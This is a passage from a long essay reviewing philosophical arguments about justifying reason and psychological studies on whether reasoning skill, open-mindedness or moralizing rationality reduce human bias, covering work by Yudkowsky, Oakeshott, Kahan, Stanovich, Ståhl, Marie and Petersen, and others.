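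### Yudkowsky's loop

Yudkowsky reaches an answer similar to Bartley's by attacking step 4. Bartley gave up on justification, whereas Yudkowsky insists that everything needs it and accepts that the reasons will eventually loop. He asks why anyone should believe that the future will be like the past, or trust Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts. The past success of these rules is a reason to trust them only for someone who already expects the future to be like the past.

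Bayes' rule does not remove the need for starting assumptions, because it needs a prior. Suppose a person draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and wants the probability that the next will be red. If she starts by thinking that every proportion of red balls is equally likely, the answer is 4/11. If she thinks the urn started with ten balls of each colour, then seven of the remaining eleven are red, and the answer is 7/11. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. They defend this way of reasoning by saying that it has never worked before, which by their own belief makes it more likely to work next time.

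The creatures' answer is as consistent as ours. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone could argue them out of it from a neutral starting point, because no such point exists, and "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock". People can only examine their minds with the minds they have. But he sees an important difference between declaring that an assumption must be accepted and continuing to examine it with one's full intelligence, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption.

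He still has to explain why the believer can't defend the Bible by quoting the Bible. He imagines a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. If believing the paper were a way of finding things out, people could learn about atoms without ever observing one. His own circular argument depends on observations of the world. He trusts his brain partly because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that always expected the opposite of what had happened before, and he learned about natural selection from evidence that could have turned out differently. By the same standard, he would take the Bible's account of its own origin more seriously if it had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry and had never been wrong about anything else.

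Yudkowsky admits that he has no precise rule for telling a respectable loop from a vicious one and relies on common sense, though the creatures with the upside-down prior could presumably appeal to their own common sense. But he can explain why we should rely on a belief that has survived criticism, and Bartley can't. Miller says that a continued failure to find fault with critical rationalism "does nothing to secure it". That is consistent, but a person deciding which bridge to cross wants a reason to think one of them is safer. Rowbottom and Bueno (2009), in *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?*, try to supply such a reason. They argue that if facts outside a person's awareness can justify her beliefs, a critical rationalist is better off in evolutionary terms than a dogmatist.

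None of this shows that reason and faith are equally justified. The woman can tell her neighbour that she has no proof that evidence works, that she will listen to any case against it, and that she has often learned from evidence that she was wrong. If he can say the same about his faith, they have something to discuss. But she can only keep an assumption open to criticism once someone has noticed it. Her trust in evidence is easy to notice because believers keep pointing it out.

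### Assumptions that look like neutrality

The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that rationalists overlook an assumption they make about knowledge. In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they learn by doing something alongside others who can already do it. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but it is little use to someone who has never been in a kitchen, because it summarises what cooks already knew how to do. Oakeshott's rationalist believes that the book contains everything worth knowing about cooking. *What Is Rationalism?* summarises his charge that rationalists try to replace practical know-how with an abstraction drawn from practice. Oakeshott thought the attempt was bound to fail, and especially tempting in politics, where planners may not suffer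 the consequences of their mistakes.

A method looks neutral because anyone can check its written rules, but checking them one by one will not reveal the assumption that whatever can't be written down doesn't matter. Oakeshott thought that even opponents of rationalism could miss this assumption. He remarked that Friedrich Hayek, the economist who attacked central planning, had produced a plan to resist all planning, and that this plan belonged to the same style of politics as the planning it opposed.

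Knowledge that nobody can put into words is a real difficulty for Bartley's programme. Miller says that people can normally criticise a hypothesis only after someone has put it into public language, so such knowledge will escape criticism. He doubts that there is much of it, citing the 193 articles he found on one website about how to shake hands. Oakeshott could answer that a person who had never shaken hands would still do it badly after reading all of them.

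Oakeshott offers no evidence about how self-described rationalists think, and his target is a style of government. Some people on LessWrong have shown that they know the danger. One of them, for example, objected to a name that would tie the group to deliberation. Oakeshott also doesn't show that practical knowledge is any freer of hidden assumptions. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, relying on skill passed from master to pupil, and the harm was shown only when people counted the deaths. The sceptics' society exists partly because experienced practitioners can be sincerely wrong about what works.

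Brian Rathbun studied a group that can be surveyed, the "rationalists" in his field of international relations. These scholars explain world politics by assuming that the people involved pursue their interests rationally, so the word describes how they think other people behave. *Subvert the dominant paradigm* (Rathbun, 2017) responds to David Lake, who as president of the International Studies Association had called the field's "isms", such as realism and liberalism, evil. Lake compared them to academic sects whose members look only for evidence that suits them, and proposed that scholars instead study actors' interests, the institutions they work within and how they interact. Rathbun argues that this approach is also an ism. It comes with a picture of self-interested individuals bargaining with one another, and scholars who adopt it will find some questions interesting and never think of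 others.

Rathbun used a 2011 survey of several thousand international relations scholars. Among those who assumed rational actors in their research, 30.6% said they belonged to no paradigm, compared with 20.9% of the others. Among scholars who build formal mathematical models, 70% said they belonged to none. Scholars who assumed rationality were also considerably more libertarian about economics, which fits the idea that their picture of politics is not neutral.

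The figures are weaker evidence of blindness than they appear. The survey asked scholars to name their paradigm but did not list rationalism, so a scholar who knew that rational choice was her paradigm could not say so. Even so, more than two-thirds of the scholars who assumed rationality did not claim to be free of paradigms. The link with libertarianism doesn't show which came first, or that it made anyone's findings wrong. Rathbun had also found in earlier work that scholars of other schools choose paradigms that match their politics, so such a leaning is not unique to rationalists. His distinctive claim is that rationalists don't notice theirs. He could test this more directly by adding rationalism to the list and counting how many of them choose it.

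## Does reasoning skill increase bias?

We can test whether good reasoners interpret evidence in favour of their own side more than other people do without settling what reason rests on. Psychologists have been trying to find out since Kahan and colleagues reported that numeracy helped people interpret a table about gun bans mainly when the correct answer suited their politics.

"More biased" can mean that skilled people get more answers wrong, that they favour their own side more (myside bias), or that skilled people on opposite sides disagree with each other more. Suppose that 50% of less skilled people read a table correctly when they like the answer and 40% do when they dislike it, compared with 70% and 60% of skilled people. The skilled group is 20 points more accurate, but both groups show the same 10-point bias, and the gap in accuracy between opponents reading the same table is also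 10 points in both groups.

### Repeating the gun-ban experiment

Kahan repeated the experiment with Ellen Peters, one of his original colleagues. They tested 1,596 people and got the same result, according to Connor and colleagues, who add that a replication by a different laboratory would be more persuasive. Nurse and Grant provided one in Australia. They had 504 people read a table about climate change, and greater numeracy again widened the gap between the two sides.

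Connor and colleagues ran their own version of Kahan's experiment with 746 people, most of them British. Participants read a table on whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants made new arrivals more or less radical. They did better when the correct answer suited their worldview, but numeracy neither increased nor reduced this bias. More numerate people on the two sides were no closer together than less numerate ones. The experiment was weaker than intended because the money ran out before it reached the planned 1,600 participants. It also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the subject online first, which Kahan's participants had not done.

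In the United States, Baker and colleagues (2020) gave 1,202 online workers six tables each and made the numbers easier for some of them. More numerate people did better on every kind of table. Liberals and conservatives at every level of numeracy made more mistakes when the answer went against them, even on the easy tables. However, one of the two common shortcuts led to the right answer on all these tables, whereas Kahan's explanation depends on the quick answer being wrong.

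Researchers also use the word "replication" for different results. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", meaning that people read a table better when the correct answer suits them. They did not find that this tendency grows with numeracy, which was Kahan's surprising claim. Writers can therefore cite their experiment as either a successful or a failed replication.

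Kahan and Peters defended the original finding in 2017, arguing that the test needs a large, representative sample of Americans and that other researchers had used small convenience samples. This criticism applies to some of the failed replications. Ballarini and Sloman tested only 55 people, nearly all of them liberal, and a guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (*Key Insight*, 2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. The general point is also sound, because learning whether a bias grows with skill requires comparing skilled and unskilled people who like the answer with skilled and unskilled people who don't, and few Americans score high on numeracy. But the original experiment has the same problem, since it also had few high scorers.

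### The 2023 test

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tried to answer the objection about samples. By their count, one independent team had reproduced Kahan's result, six had failed to and three had mixed results. The failures include the preregistered experiment in Maguire, Persson and colleagues' *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022). The mixed results include Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021).

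Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as Kahan, from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC builds by random sampling of the US population. When asked, a researcher from the original study agreed that the panel was representative enough. Stagnaro and colleagues also registered their plan before collecting the data.

Each participant got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on it and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, and said whether the policy had raised or lowered something such as gun deaths. The table used the same four numbers as Kahan's, and the correct answer was chosen at random.

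People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more likely to be right. Each unit of numeracy in the statistical model went with an extra 11.1 points of accuracy when the answer suited the participant and 11.0 points when it didn't, whereas Kahan's theory predicts a much smaller gain when the answer is unwelcome. The interaction, which measures how far numeracy changed the effect of politics, was 0.002 (p = 0.94). If numeracy made no difference to the bias, chance alone would produce an interaction at least that large 94% of the time.

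On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the results leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. The bias was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy scores and 2 points among those above the median, too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't show that numeracy reduces bias about guns, because only about a fifth of the sample had this topic and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.089). The results on taxation leaned in Kahan's direction and were about as uncertain (p = 0.069).

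Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior beliefs could explain the bias. People were 6.1 points more accurate when the answer matched their existing view of the policy, but controlling for this only reduced the effect of political identity from 9.3 points to 8.1. Neither effect grew with numeracy. This counts against Kahan's view, and also against earlier work by Stagnaro's co-authors Tappin and Rand with Pennycook, which had suggested that skilled people rely more on their prior beliefs.

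So Kahan seems to be right that people read data less well when it goes against their side, but wrong that the most numerate people do this most. Better reasoners in this sample made fewer mistakes but were just as biased. Participants only chose between two answers to an arithmetic problem, so the test could not measure the skill that worries Schwitzgebel and Ellis, which is finding something plausible to say.

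### Tests since then

In most of these experiments, each participant sees one table, so researchers can measure the bias of a group but not of a person. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, avoided this by showing each participant two invented studies. In one, stricter rules cut carbon emissions, and in the other, they raised them. The figures were equally strong in opposite directions. Participants rated each study from 1 (the rules raise emissions) to 6 (the rules lower them). A fair reader who gives the favourable study a 5 should give the unfavourable one a 2. Someone who gives them a 6 and a 3 has favoured the rules both times.

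In two British samples, of 556 and 1,198 people, participants leaned slightly towards their own opinion of such rules (the correlations were .09 and .11). Numeracy did not reliably change this. There was weak evidence in the first sample that more numerate people leaned more (p = .073), but none in the larger second sample (p = .907). More numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies they were shown pointed in opposite directions. Hutmacher and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard, and found no reliable connection with how far people leaned towards their own opinion. This result is especially relevant to rationalists, many of whom would say they enjoy thinking hard.

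Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, found that numerical skill helped less on a political question than on a neutral one. British participants read either about a skin cream or about whether support for extremism had risen or fallen in German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Highly numerate people were right 88.5% of the time about the cream and 68.3% of the time about the prayer rooms. In a second experiment, the figures were 85.4% and 75.4%. Less numerate people did about equally badly on both subjects.

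Skilled people therefore lost much of their advantage when the subject became political. But their accuracy had further to fall, since less numerate people were right less than half the time even about the cream. Nor did the loss come from favouring their own side more than others did. When Gustafsson and colleagues compared people who scored very high and very low on a scale of authoritarian attitudes, each group tended to do better when the answer suited it, and numeracy did not strengthen this tendency. The analysis could have missed a modest effect, because it used only the ends of the scale, about a third of each sample.

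The bias shrank when the answer was easier to see. In the second experiment, highly authoritarian participants were right 64% of the time when the table linked generous rules to more extremism and 31% of the time when it linked them to less. Gustafsson and colleagues then showed everyone the same table again with the percentages filled in, and the figures became 64% and 62%. No comparison group saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Still, most of the bias seems to depend on the evidence being easy to misread.

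Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 American online workers either the gun-ban or the skin-cream problem. Numeracy did not widen the gap when they grouped people by party and ideology, but it did when they grouped them by what they had said beforehand about whether gun control reduces crime. This fits the idea that skilled people rely more on what they already think is true, but Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a better sample and did not find it. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 responses, which gives less protection against seeing what they hoped to see.

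### Wider disagreement without more bias

The best evidence that ability increases polarization comes from outside these experiments. For *Ability-related political polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Shoots-Reinhard, Goodwin and colleagues (2021), including Kahan's colleague Ellen Peters, surveyed 1,267 Americans five times between February and July 2020 and tested their verbal and numeric ability. *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2021) reports that liberals said they were more distressed by the pandemic than conservatives did, and saw it as a greater threat to their finances and to supplies of food and medicine. Conservatives were less willing to buy products from Wuhan. These differences were wider among people with high verbal ability, but not among people with high numeric ability, the skill in Kahan's theory.

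Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate panel of 4,494 people, where greater verbal ability was also associated with a wider split over Medicare for All and banning some semi-automatic rifles. The pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, though the first group was a convenience sample.

But answers about fear can't be marked right or wrong. If one able person was very worried about the virus in April 2020 and another was hardly worried, we can't tell from the survey which of them had misjudged the evidence, or whether either had.

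Imagine two towns with one newspaper each. Everyone starts out thinking that a new virus is as likely to be dangerous as not. The first town's paper prints reports that point to danger, the second's prints reports that point to safety, and each report should double the odds of whatever it supports. Casual readers, who see one report each, will end up 67% sure that the virus is dangerous in the first town and 33% sure in the second. Able readers, who see four, will end up 94% sure in the first town and 6% sure in the second. The able readers are 88 points apart and the casual readers only 33, although all of them correctly weighed every report they read.

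Something like this may have happened in 2020. People who scored higher on the verbal test got more of their news from outlets on their own side, such as the *New York Times* for liberals and Fox News for conservatives. Able people could still be biased under this explanation. A reader who knows that her paper prints only one kind of report should discount what she reads there, and she may have chosen the paper because she liked its conclusions. The well-informed students in Taber and Lodge's experiment also mostly opened arguments from their own side. If skilled people are more biased in what they choose to read, experiments with tables will miss it, because the experimenter chooses the evidence. Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues also found some bias in interpretation. When cases were still rare, conservatives were more likely than liberals to expect them to stay rare, and this contributed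 to the split too.

People can also become both more accurate and more divided. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, surveyed the three countries in March and December 2020. In December, but not in March, they found some sign that more cognitively sophisticated Americans were further apart politically. Yet in all three countries and on both sides of politics, more cognitively sophisticated people held fewer false beliefs about the virus and were less hesitant about vaccines.

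These results are compatible if skill removes more errors on one side than the other. For example, suppose unskilled members of two parties get 40% and 50% of questions about the virus wrong, and skilled members get 20% and 40% wrong. Skill has helped both parties, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 20. Anyone who looked only at the gap would think skill had made people less accurate.

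*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* also links skill with division in opinions about immigration. But it cites earlier work in which less numerate people were more susceptible to motivated reasoning about a ban on Muslim immigration.

### Myside bias and intelligence

Stanovich and West studied many well-known errors of reasoning to find out which ones intelligent people avoid. For a 2007 paper, they had 1,484 university students judge disputed factual claims related to the students' own lives, such as their smoking, drinking or religion, without asking them to be impartial. They then compared the judgments of smokers and non-smokers, or of devout and less devout students. Each group tended to judge the claims from its own perspective, and more intelligent students did this about as much as the rest.

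Stanovich and West concluded that myside bias, unlike most of the errors they studied, has almost nothing to do with intelligence. This differs from Kahan's claim that the bias grows with intelligence. The large 2023 experiment, which used a different kind of task and a national sample, had the same result as Stanovich and West's work.

Psychologists measure people's attitude to evidence with questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking, which ask, for example, whether people should always weigh evidence that contradicts their own views. People who score high do not show less myside bias, according to a review by Stanovich and Maggie Toplak that Ball and Richardson (2025) summarise in *Metareasoning*. This is strange because actively open-minded thinking is supposed to guard against favouring one's own opinion, and Dolan quotes Shoots-Reinhard recommending it as a remedy for polarisation.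 High scorers do perform better on most tests of rational thinking and are less likely to believe conspiracy theories.

Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the problem may lie in how people monitor their own thinking. To weigh a rival belief, a person has to notice that there is one. The woman in the sceptics' society would surely have agreed that people should consider evidence against their opinions, but when the school study arrived, it didn't occur to her that there might be any. Another suggestion is that open-mindedness helps with weakly held beliefs but not with convictions.

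Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested 15 traits in two preregistered studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*. In the first, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines as true or false. Half the headlines were true, and half of the true and half of the false ones favoured Democrats, while the rest favoured Republicans. In the second, 222 people, mostly British, judged 80 statements for or against COVID-19 vaccines in the same way.

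Hubeny and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure a person's willingness to believe separately from her ability to tell true from false. The theory starts from the share of true statements she accepts (hits) and the share of false ones she accepts (false alarms). A function called *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve.

- Ability to tell true from false = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)
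- Threshold for accepting a statement = −½ × [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]
- Myside bias = threshold for unwelcome statements − threshold for welcome ones

Suppose a Democrat accepts 60% of the true headlines that favour her party and 30% of the false ones. She accepts 40% of the true headlines that favour Republicans and 15% of the false ones. She tells true from false equally well for both kinds, with a score of 0.78. But her threshold for accepting a headline is 0.14 when it favours her party and 0.64 when it favours Republicans, so her myside bias, the difference between the two, is about 0.5. The average was 0.66 in the study of politics and 0.90 in the study of vaccines.

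The correlations below show how four of the traits were related to the two abilities that matter here.

| | Telling true from false (politics) | Telling true from false (vaccines) | Myside bias (politics) | Myside bias (vaccines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | .30 | .32 | .11 | −.12 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .28 | .37 | .13 | −.12 |
| Intellectual humility | .10 | .07 | −.09 | −.08 |
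| Identifying with like-minded people | .00 | −.10 | .00 | .04 |

In both studies, careful and open-minded people were clearly better at telling true from false, but they were not reliably less biased. The only statistically reliable figure in the two myside bias columns is .13, which means that open-minded people were slightly *more* biased about politics. It fell to .05 once Hubeny and colleagues controlled for party, because Democrats and Republicans differed on some of the measures.

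People who identified strongly with others who shared their views were no more biased than anyone else, contrary to Hubeny and colleagues' prediction. This is evidence against the idea that attachment to a group drives the bias. However, the questionnaire asked about "people who share my views" in general, and someone may care little about such people but a lot about what her friends at a weekly meeting think of her.

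With samples this small, Hubeny and colleagues could have missed weak relationships. Some people were far more biased than others, and these differences predicted which false statements they would believe, so the failure to find a relationship wasn't because everyone was equally biased or the measure was pure noise. Hubeny and colleagues suggest that bias may depend more on the topic than on the person, so that someone may be very biased about vaccines and hardly at all about taxes. If so, looking for a biased type of person is a mistake. Their measure also can't distinguish loyalty from reasonable prior beliefs.

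### People who reason for a living

The people in these studies were students, online workers and members of survey panels. Schwitzgebel and Cushman instead gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, including two famous cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse.

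People's answers to the trolley problems depend on which one they read first. Those who have just condemned pushing someone in front of the trolley tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly than those who start with the switch. In experiments published in 2012, the order affected philosophers no less than other people, although one might expect a philosopher who has taught these problems for years to have a settled view of both. The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect.

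An order effect is not motivated reasoning, because philosophers have no reason to want the push to come first and gain nothing by judging the switch harshly. The likely cause is a reasonable wish to be consistent with one's previous answer. The experiments show that expertise did not protect philosophers from an influence they would all agree is irrelevant, but they can't show that philosophers bend arguments towards conclusions they like. The change in principles comes closer to rationalisation, because a philosopher who accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading the problems in one order would presumably defend it with arguments and not mention the order.

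In a second set of experiments, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the problem and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected, and neither were those who said they were experts on these problems.

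## Does valuing rationality make people less biased?

The self-declared experts on trolley problems showed that a high opinion of one's own reasoning does not protect against bias. Caring about good reasoning might work better, because it gives people a motive to look for their own mistakes, and reasoning skill helps little if they never look for them.

Ståhl and van Prooijen found some support for this idea. People who did well on reasoning tests were less likely to believe in paranormal phenomena, but only if they valued rationality highly. The same pattern held for conspiracy theories in the first of their two studies but not in the second. So skill may not be enough without the motivation to use it. However, most people who prize reason don't want ghosts to exist, so it is easy for them to reject the belief that they do. The woman in the sceptics' society would have passed this test,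 but she ran into trouble with a study she liked.

### Rationality as a duty

The Importance of Rationality Scale measures how much a person wants to be rational, and the Moralized Rationality Scale measures how much she thinks everyone ought to be. Someone can want to be rational herself without thinking it immoral for others not to be. One statement on the moral scale is "Holding on to beliefs when there is substantial evidence against them is immoral."

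In the first five of their eight studies, Ståhl and colleagues checked that the moral scale measures something distinct. People's scores were stable over four months and spanned the whole scale. High scorers believed more in science and less in the paranormal, were less religious, and were more likely to count rationality as a trait of a moral role model. Familiar moral concerns, such as preventing harm or being loyal, did not account for the scores. The last three studies examined how people who moralise rationality treat others, and controlled throughout for how important rationality was to each participant personally.

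In the sixth study, 579 Americans read about a man called John. Some read that he bought shares because of astrology, treated an illness with an alternative remedy, or believed the biblical account of creation. Others read that he studied relevant information before buying, took regular medicine, or accepted evolution. Participants rated the morality of what he did from 1 to 7. Strong moralisers, one standard deviation above the average on the moralising scale (higher than about five people in six), gave the irrational John 4.74 and the rational John 5.88. Weak moralisers, one standard deviation below the average, gave 5.45 and 5.72, a difference that could be due to chance. Strong moralisers also cooled more towards the irrational John as a possible neighbour, colleague or relative by marriage. But their rating of 4.74 was still above the midpoint of 4, so on average even they did not think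 he had behaved badly.

The seventh study produced a harsher reaction. A doctor, Richard, advises a devout Christian patient with unexplained symptoms to pray for better health. Half of the 253 participants read that he thinks God answers prayers, and half that he thinks prayer will work as a placebo. On a scale from 1 to 7, strong moralisers' wish to see him punished averaged 3.96 if he believed in prayer and 2.22 if he didn't. Among weak moralisers, the averages were 2.28 and 2.02. The patient gets the same advice in both versions, so the strong moralisers were reacting to what the doctor believed. Someone who cared more about honesty might have been harder on him when he recommended prayer without believing that God answers it.

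In their eighth study, Ståhl and colleagues asked 311 students and staff at a Chicago university how they would divide $50 among six invented charities. One of these, the Skeptic Alliance, aimed to stop irrational beliefs from spreading, and it received $4.18 on average. Each extra point on the moral scale was associated with about $2 more for the Alliance. Each extra point on the importance scale was associated with 95 cents more, which fell just short of statistical significance. Participants gave away no real money, but the result suggests why some people join sceptics' societies while others who like clear thinking just as much do not.

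None of these studies shows that moralisers weigh evidence unfairly. In the scenarios, the irrational person was always someone else, who held a belief that most moralisers already rejected. A person who judges astrologers harshly can still examine her own opinions carefully. Ståhl and colleagues suggest only that moral conviction may explain why advocates of science often come across as angry and intolerant. This conviction would become a problem for reasoning if moralisers were as quick to condemn political opponents, since people on each side of politics tend to think the other side is irrational.

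### Sharing attacks on opponents

The researchers Antoine Marie and Michael Bang Petersen tested whether people who moralise rationality behave better in political arguments. They predicted that such people would behave worse, contrary to what many intellectuals assume. Marie and Petersen reasoned that politics attracts people who want status, that these people like to attack their opponents, and that an attack looks better when it seems to serve the truth. They give the example of Dutch conspiracy theorists who described themselves as free thinkers surrounded by sheep. In *Moralizing rationality*, a post on the blog antoinemariesci, Marie compares the process to a "sincere, post hoc rationalization", in which people who enjoy political combat come to believe that they speak for reason.

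Marie and Petersen ran three surveys of American Democrats and Republicans, with 4,800 participants in all. The first, of 1,104 people in September 2021, was exploratory. Marie and Petersen registered their predictions before the other two, which surveyed 2,571 people that November and 1,125 in January 2024. The polling firm YouGov chose the last group to resemble the US population. Participants filled in the Moralized Rationality Scale and other questionnaires, then saw news headlines with pictures and rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to share each one on social media. Some headlines attacked Democrats and others Republicans. Some of these political headlines reported real events and others were false, and Marie and Petersen had made up many of the false ones. The first two surveys also included true, harmless stories about animals.

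The figures below show how much more willing people were to share each kind of story for every standard deviation they scored higher on moralised rationality. Willingness to share is also measured in standard deviations, and the figures are adjusted for age, sex and education.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attacks on the other party | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
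| True attacks on the other party | not included | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| False attacks on one's own party | 0.06 | 0.01 (not reliable) | 0.11 |
| True attacks on one's own party | not included | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Neutral animal stories | 0.09 | 0.11 | not included |

As Marie and Petersen predicted, people who moralised rationality were more willing to share hostile stories about their opponents, including invented ones. The effects are small, and they look less partisan when compared with the effects for other stories. In the second survey, the link between moralising rationality and willingness to share was about as strong for a story about animals (0.11) as for a false attack on the other party (0.12). In the third, which has the most representative sample, the link was as strong for attacks on people's own side as for attacks on the other. Some of the link may therefore come from moralisers liking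 to post in general.

Status-seeking statistically explained much of the link between moralising rationality and sharing false attacks on opponents. Marie and Petersen measured it with a moral grandstanding scale, which covers, for instance, whether people air their moral and political views to upset the other side, and a measure of willingness to take great risks for wealth or fame. People who scored high on grandstanding were more willing to share false attacks (0.40, 0.36 and 0.26 in the three surveys) and also moralised rationality more (0.29, 0.23 and 0.36). Controlling for both measures reduced the link from 0.11 to 0.05 in the first survey, from 0.12 to 0.04 in the second and from 0.11 to 0.01 in the third.

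This fits their theory, but the grandstanding scale partly measures the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Someone who agrees that she airs her political views to upset opponents has nearly said that she would share a headline that makes them look bad. Controlling for such answers would shrink the link between moralising and sharing even if respondents had no interest in status. The other measure, which doesn't mention politics, had a weaker connection with moralised rationality (0.13 and 0.16) and none in the second survey.

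The most direct evidence on bias comes from the second survey, in which Marie and Petersen asked a random half of participants how accurate each headline was, instead of whether they would share it. People who moralised rationality were no more likely to believe false attacks on the other party (0.01) and slightly less likely to believe false attacks on their own (−0.04), but the difference between those figures could easily be chance. So moralising rationality was linked to neither fairer nor more one-sided beliefs. Because different people answered the two questions, the survey cannot show whether those who wanted to share a false story believed it.

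All of these links are correlations, and people do not always share what they say they would. The participants were committed partisans in an unusually hostile period of American politics. Marie and Petersen measured a value, not group membership, so their results could be quite wrong about LessWrong regulars or members of sceptics' societies, who may moralise rationality for other reasons. Marie and Petersen say that some people low in self-assertion probably moralise rationality because they want the truth, and Marie hopes that status matters less among scientists.

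### Intellectual humility

Marie and Petersen also measured intellectual humility in their second and third surveys, with 22 statements such as "I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them." For each standard deviation increase in humility, people were less willing to share attacks on opponents, whether false (−0.16 and −0.12) or true (−0.13 and −0.11). Humility was unrelated to willingness to share the animal stories, so humble people were not simply less willing to post in general.

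Humble people also judged the headlines better. They were less likely to believe false attacks on the other party (−0.18), but barely less likely to believe true ones (−0.03) and slightly more likely to believe the animal stories (0.05). Humility was more weakly linked to disbelief in false attacks on people's own party (−0.06). Humble people were therefore less inclined than others to believe a false headline because it favoured their side. This is as close as these surveys come to showing that an attitude goes with less bias.

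This is consistent with the weak and unreliable link between humility and myside bias that Hubeny and colleagues found in two small samples. Humility probably reduces bias only a little, if at all.

People who considered rationality a duty tended to be slightly less humble about their own judgment (correlations of −.10 and −.23), though one might expect them to be more humble, since evidence can always turn against them. Moralised rationality was also almost unrelated to enjoying hard thinking (.06 and .07) and more strongly related to wanting definite answers (.24). The wording may be one reason. The humility statements concern the respondent's own readiness to be wrong, but someone can agree with "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs" while thinking only of other people. The personal scale, on the importance of examining one's own beliefs, is closer to humility.

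Humility is hard to measure by questionnaire because boastful people may overrate their openness to criticism and modest people may underrate theirs. If this happens often, the surveys will have understated the effects of humility. They could also have overstated them, if people who describe themselves as humble also like to appear cautious about lurid headlines.

### Seeing bias in everyone else

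If valuing or practising good reasoning made people more realistic about themselves, able and open-minded people should have a smaller bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich tested this in 2012 by comparing participants' blind spots with their college entrance test scores, cognitive reflection scores, enjoyment of thinking and actively open-minded thinking. On all four measures, people who scored higher tended to have a slightly larger blind spot.

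That result concerns self-image, and Lehrer was wrong to read it as showing that clever people reason worse. West's team also tested how biased the participants were, and the size of a person's blind spot was mostly unrelated to their performance on those tests. People who thought they were as biased as everyone else were generally no less biased.

The clever participants might still have been right. If clever people are less biased than average, those who say so don't have a blind spot. Mandel and colleagues called this the cognitive sophistication hypothesis and tested it with 404 people in their second experiment. Participants did short tasks on six biases, a ten-question ability test, and a questionnaire on open-minded thinking. They rated themselves and the average respondent in separate blocks, with other tasks in between.

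People again rated themselves as less biased than others, at 4.36 against 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was slightly wider among people with higher ability (r = .20) and among those who endorsed open-minded thinking (r = .19). People with higher ability showed less bias on three of the six tasks: outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out), anchoring (drifting towards a number one has just seen) and belief bias (calling an argument valid because its conclusion sounds true). Ability made no reliable difference on the other three. But people who claimed a greater advantage over others generally did no better on the tasks. A larger gap went with less bias only for the halo effect, the tendency to think well of attractive people in other respects. Mandel and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

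The result for open-mindedness matters more here, because the questionnaire measures what people think they ought to do with evidence. People who agreed that one should consider evidence against one's beliefs also saw a bigger gap in bias between themselves and others, though they were reliably less biased on only one of the six tasks. The relationships are weak and arose differently in the two experiments. More able people gave themselves lower bias ratings in the first and gave others higher ones in the second. Subtracting one rating from the other hides this distinction, and Mandel and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier researchers disagreed about whether clever people have a larger blind spot.

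Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed a second explanation, that people look inward to check themselves for bias but judge others by how people generally behave. Because most biases leave no trace in conscious thought, even sincere self-examination would miss them. Mandel and colleagues found only weak support for this explanation. Their participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inward even when judging themselves, though the difference was smaller than when they judged others. The tendency to look inward explained about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

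Mandel and colleagues preferred the third explanation, that much of the gap comes from the wording of the descriptions. The first study of the blind spot, which Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross published in 2002, supports this explanation. When people rated themselves, one of their parents and the average American, they judged the parent about as unbiased as themselves. People may credit anyone they know as an individual with the same fairness, or they may just be fond of their parents.

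Two other findings are harder to attribute to the wording. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) found that people are more willing to admit to bias in the abstract than in any particular case, and that they think a personal connection to an issue makes their own view better informed but their opponents' view biased. A rationalist might therefore sincerely say that she is as biased as anyone, yet go a year without noticing an example of her own bias. The woman in the sceptics' society would probably claim that her campaigning had taught her a lot about school programmes, and might think that her friend who prays had a stake in the prayer study.

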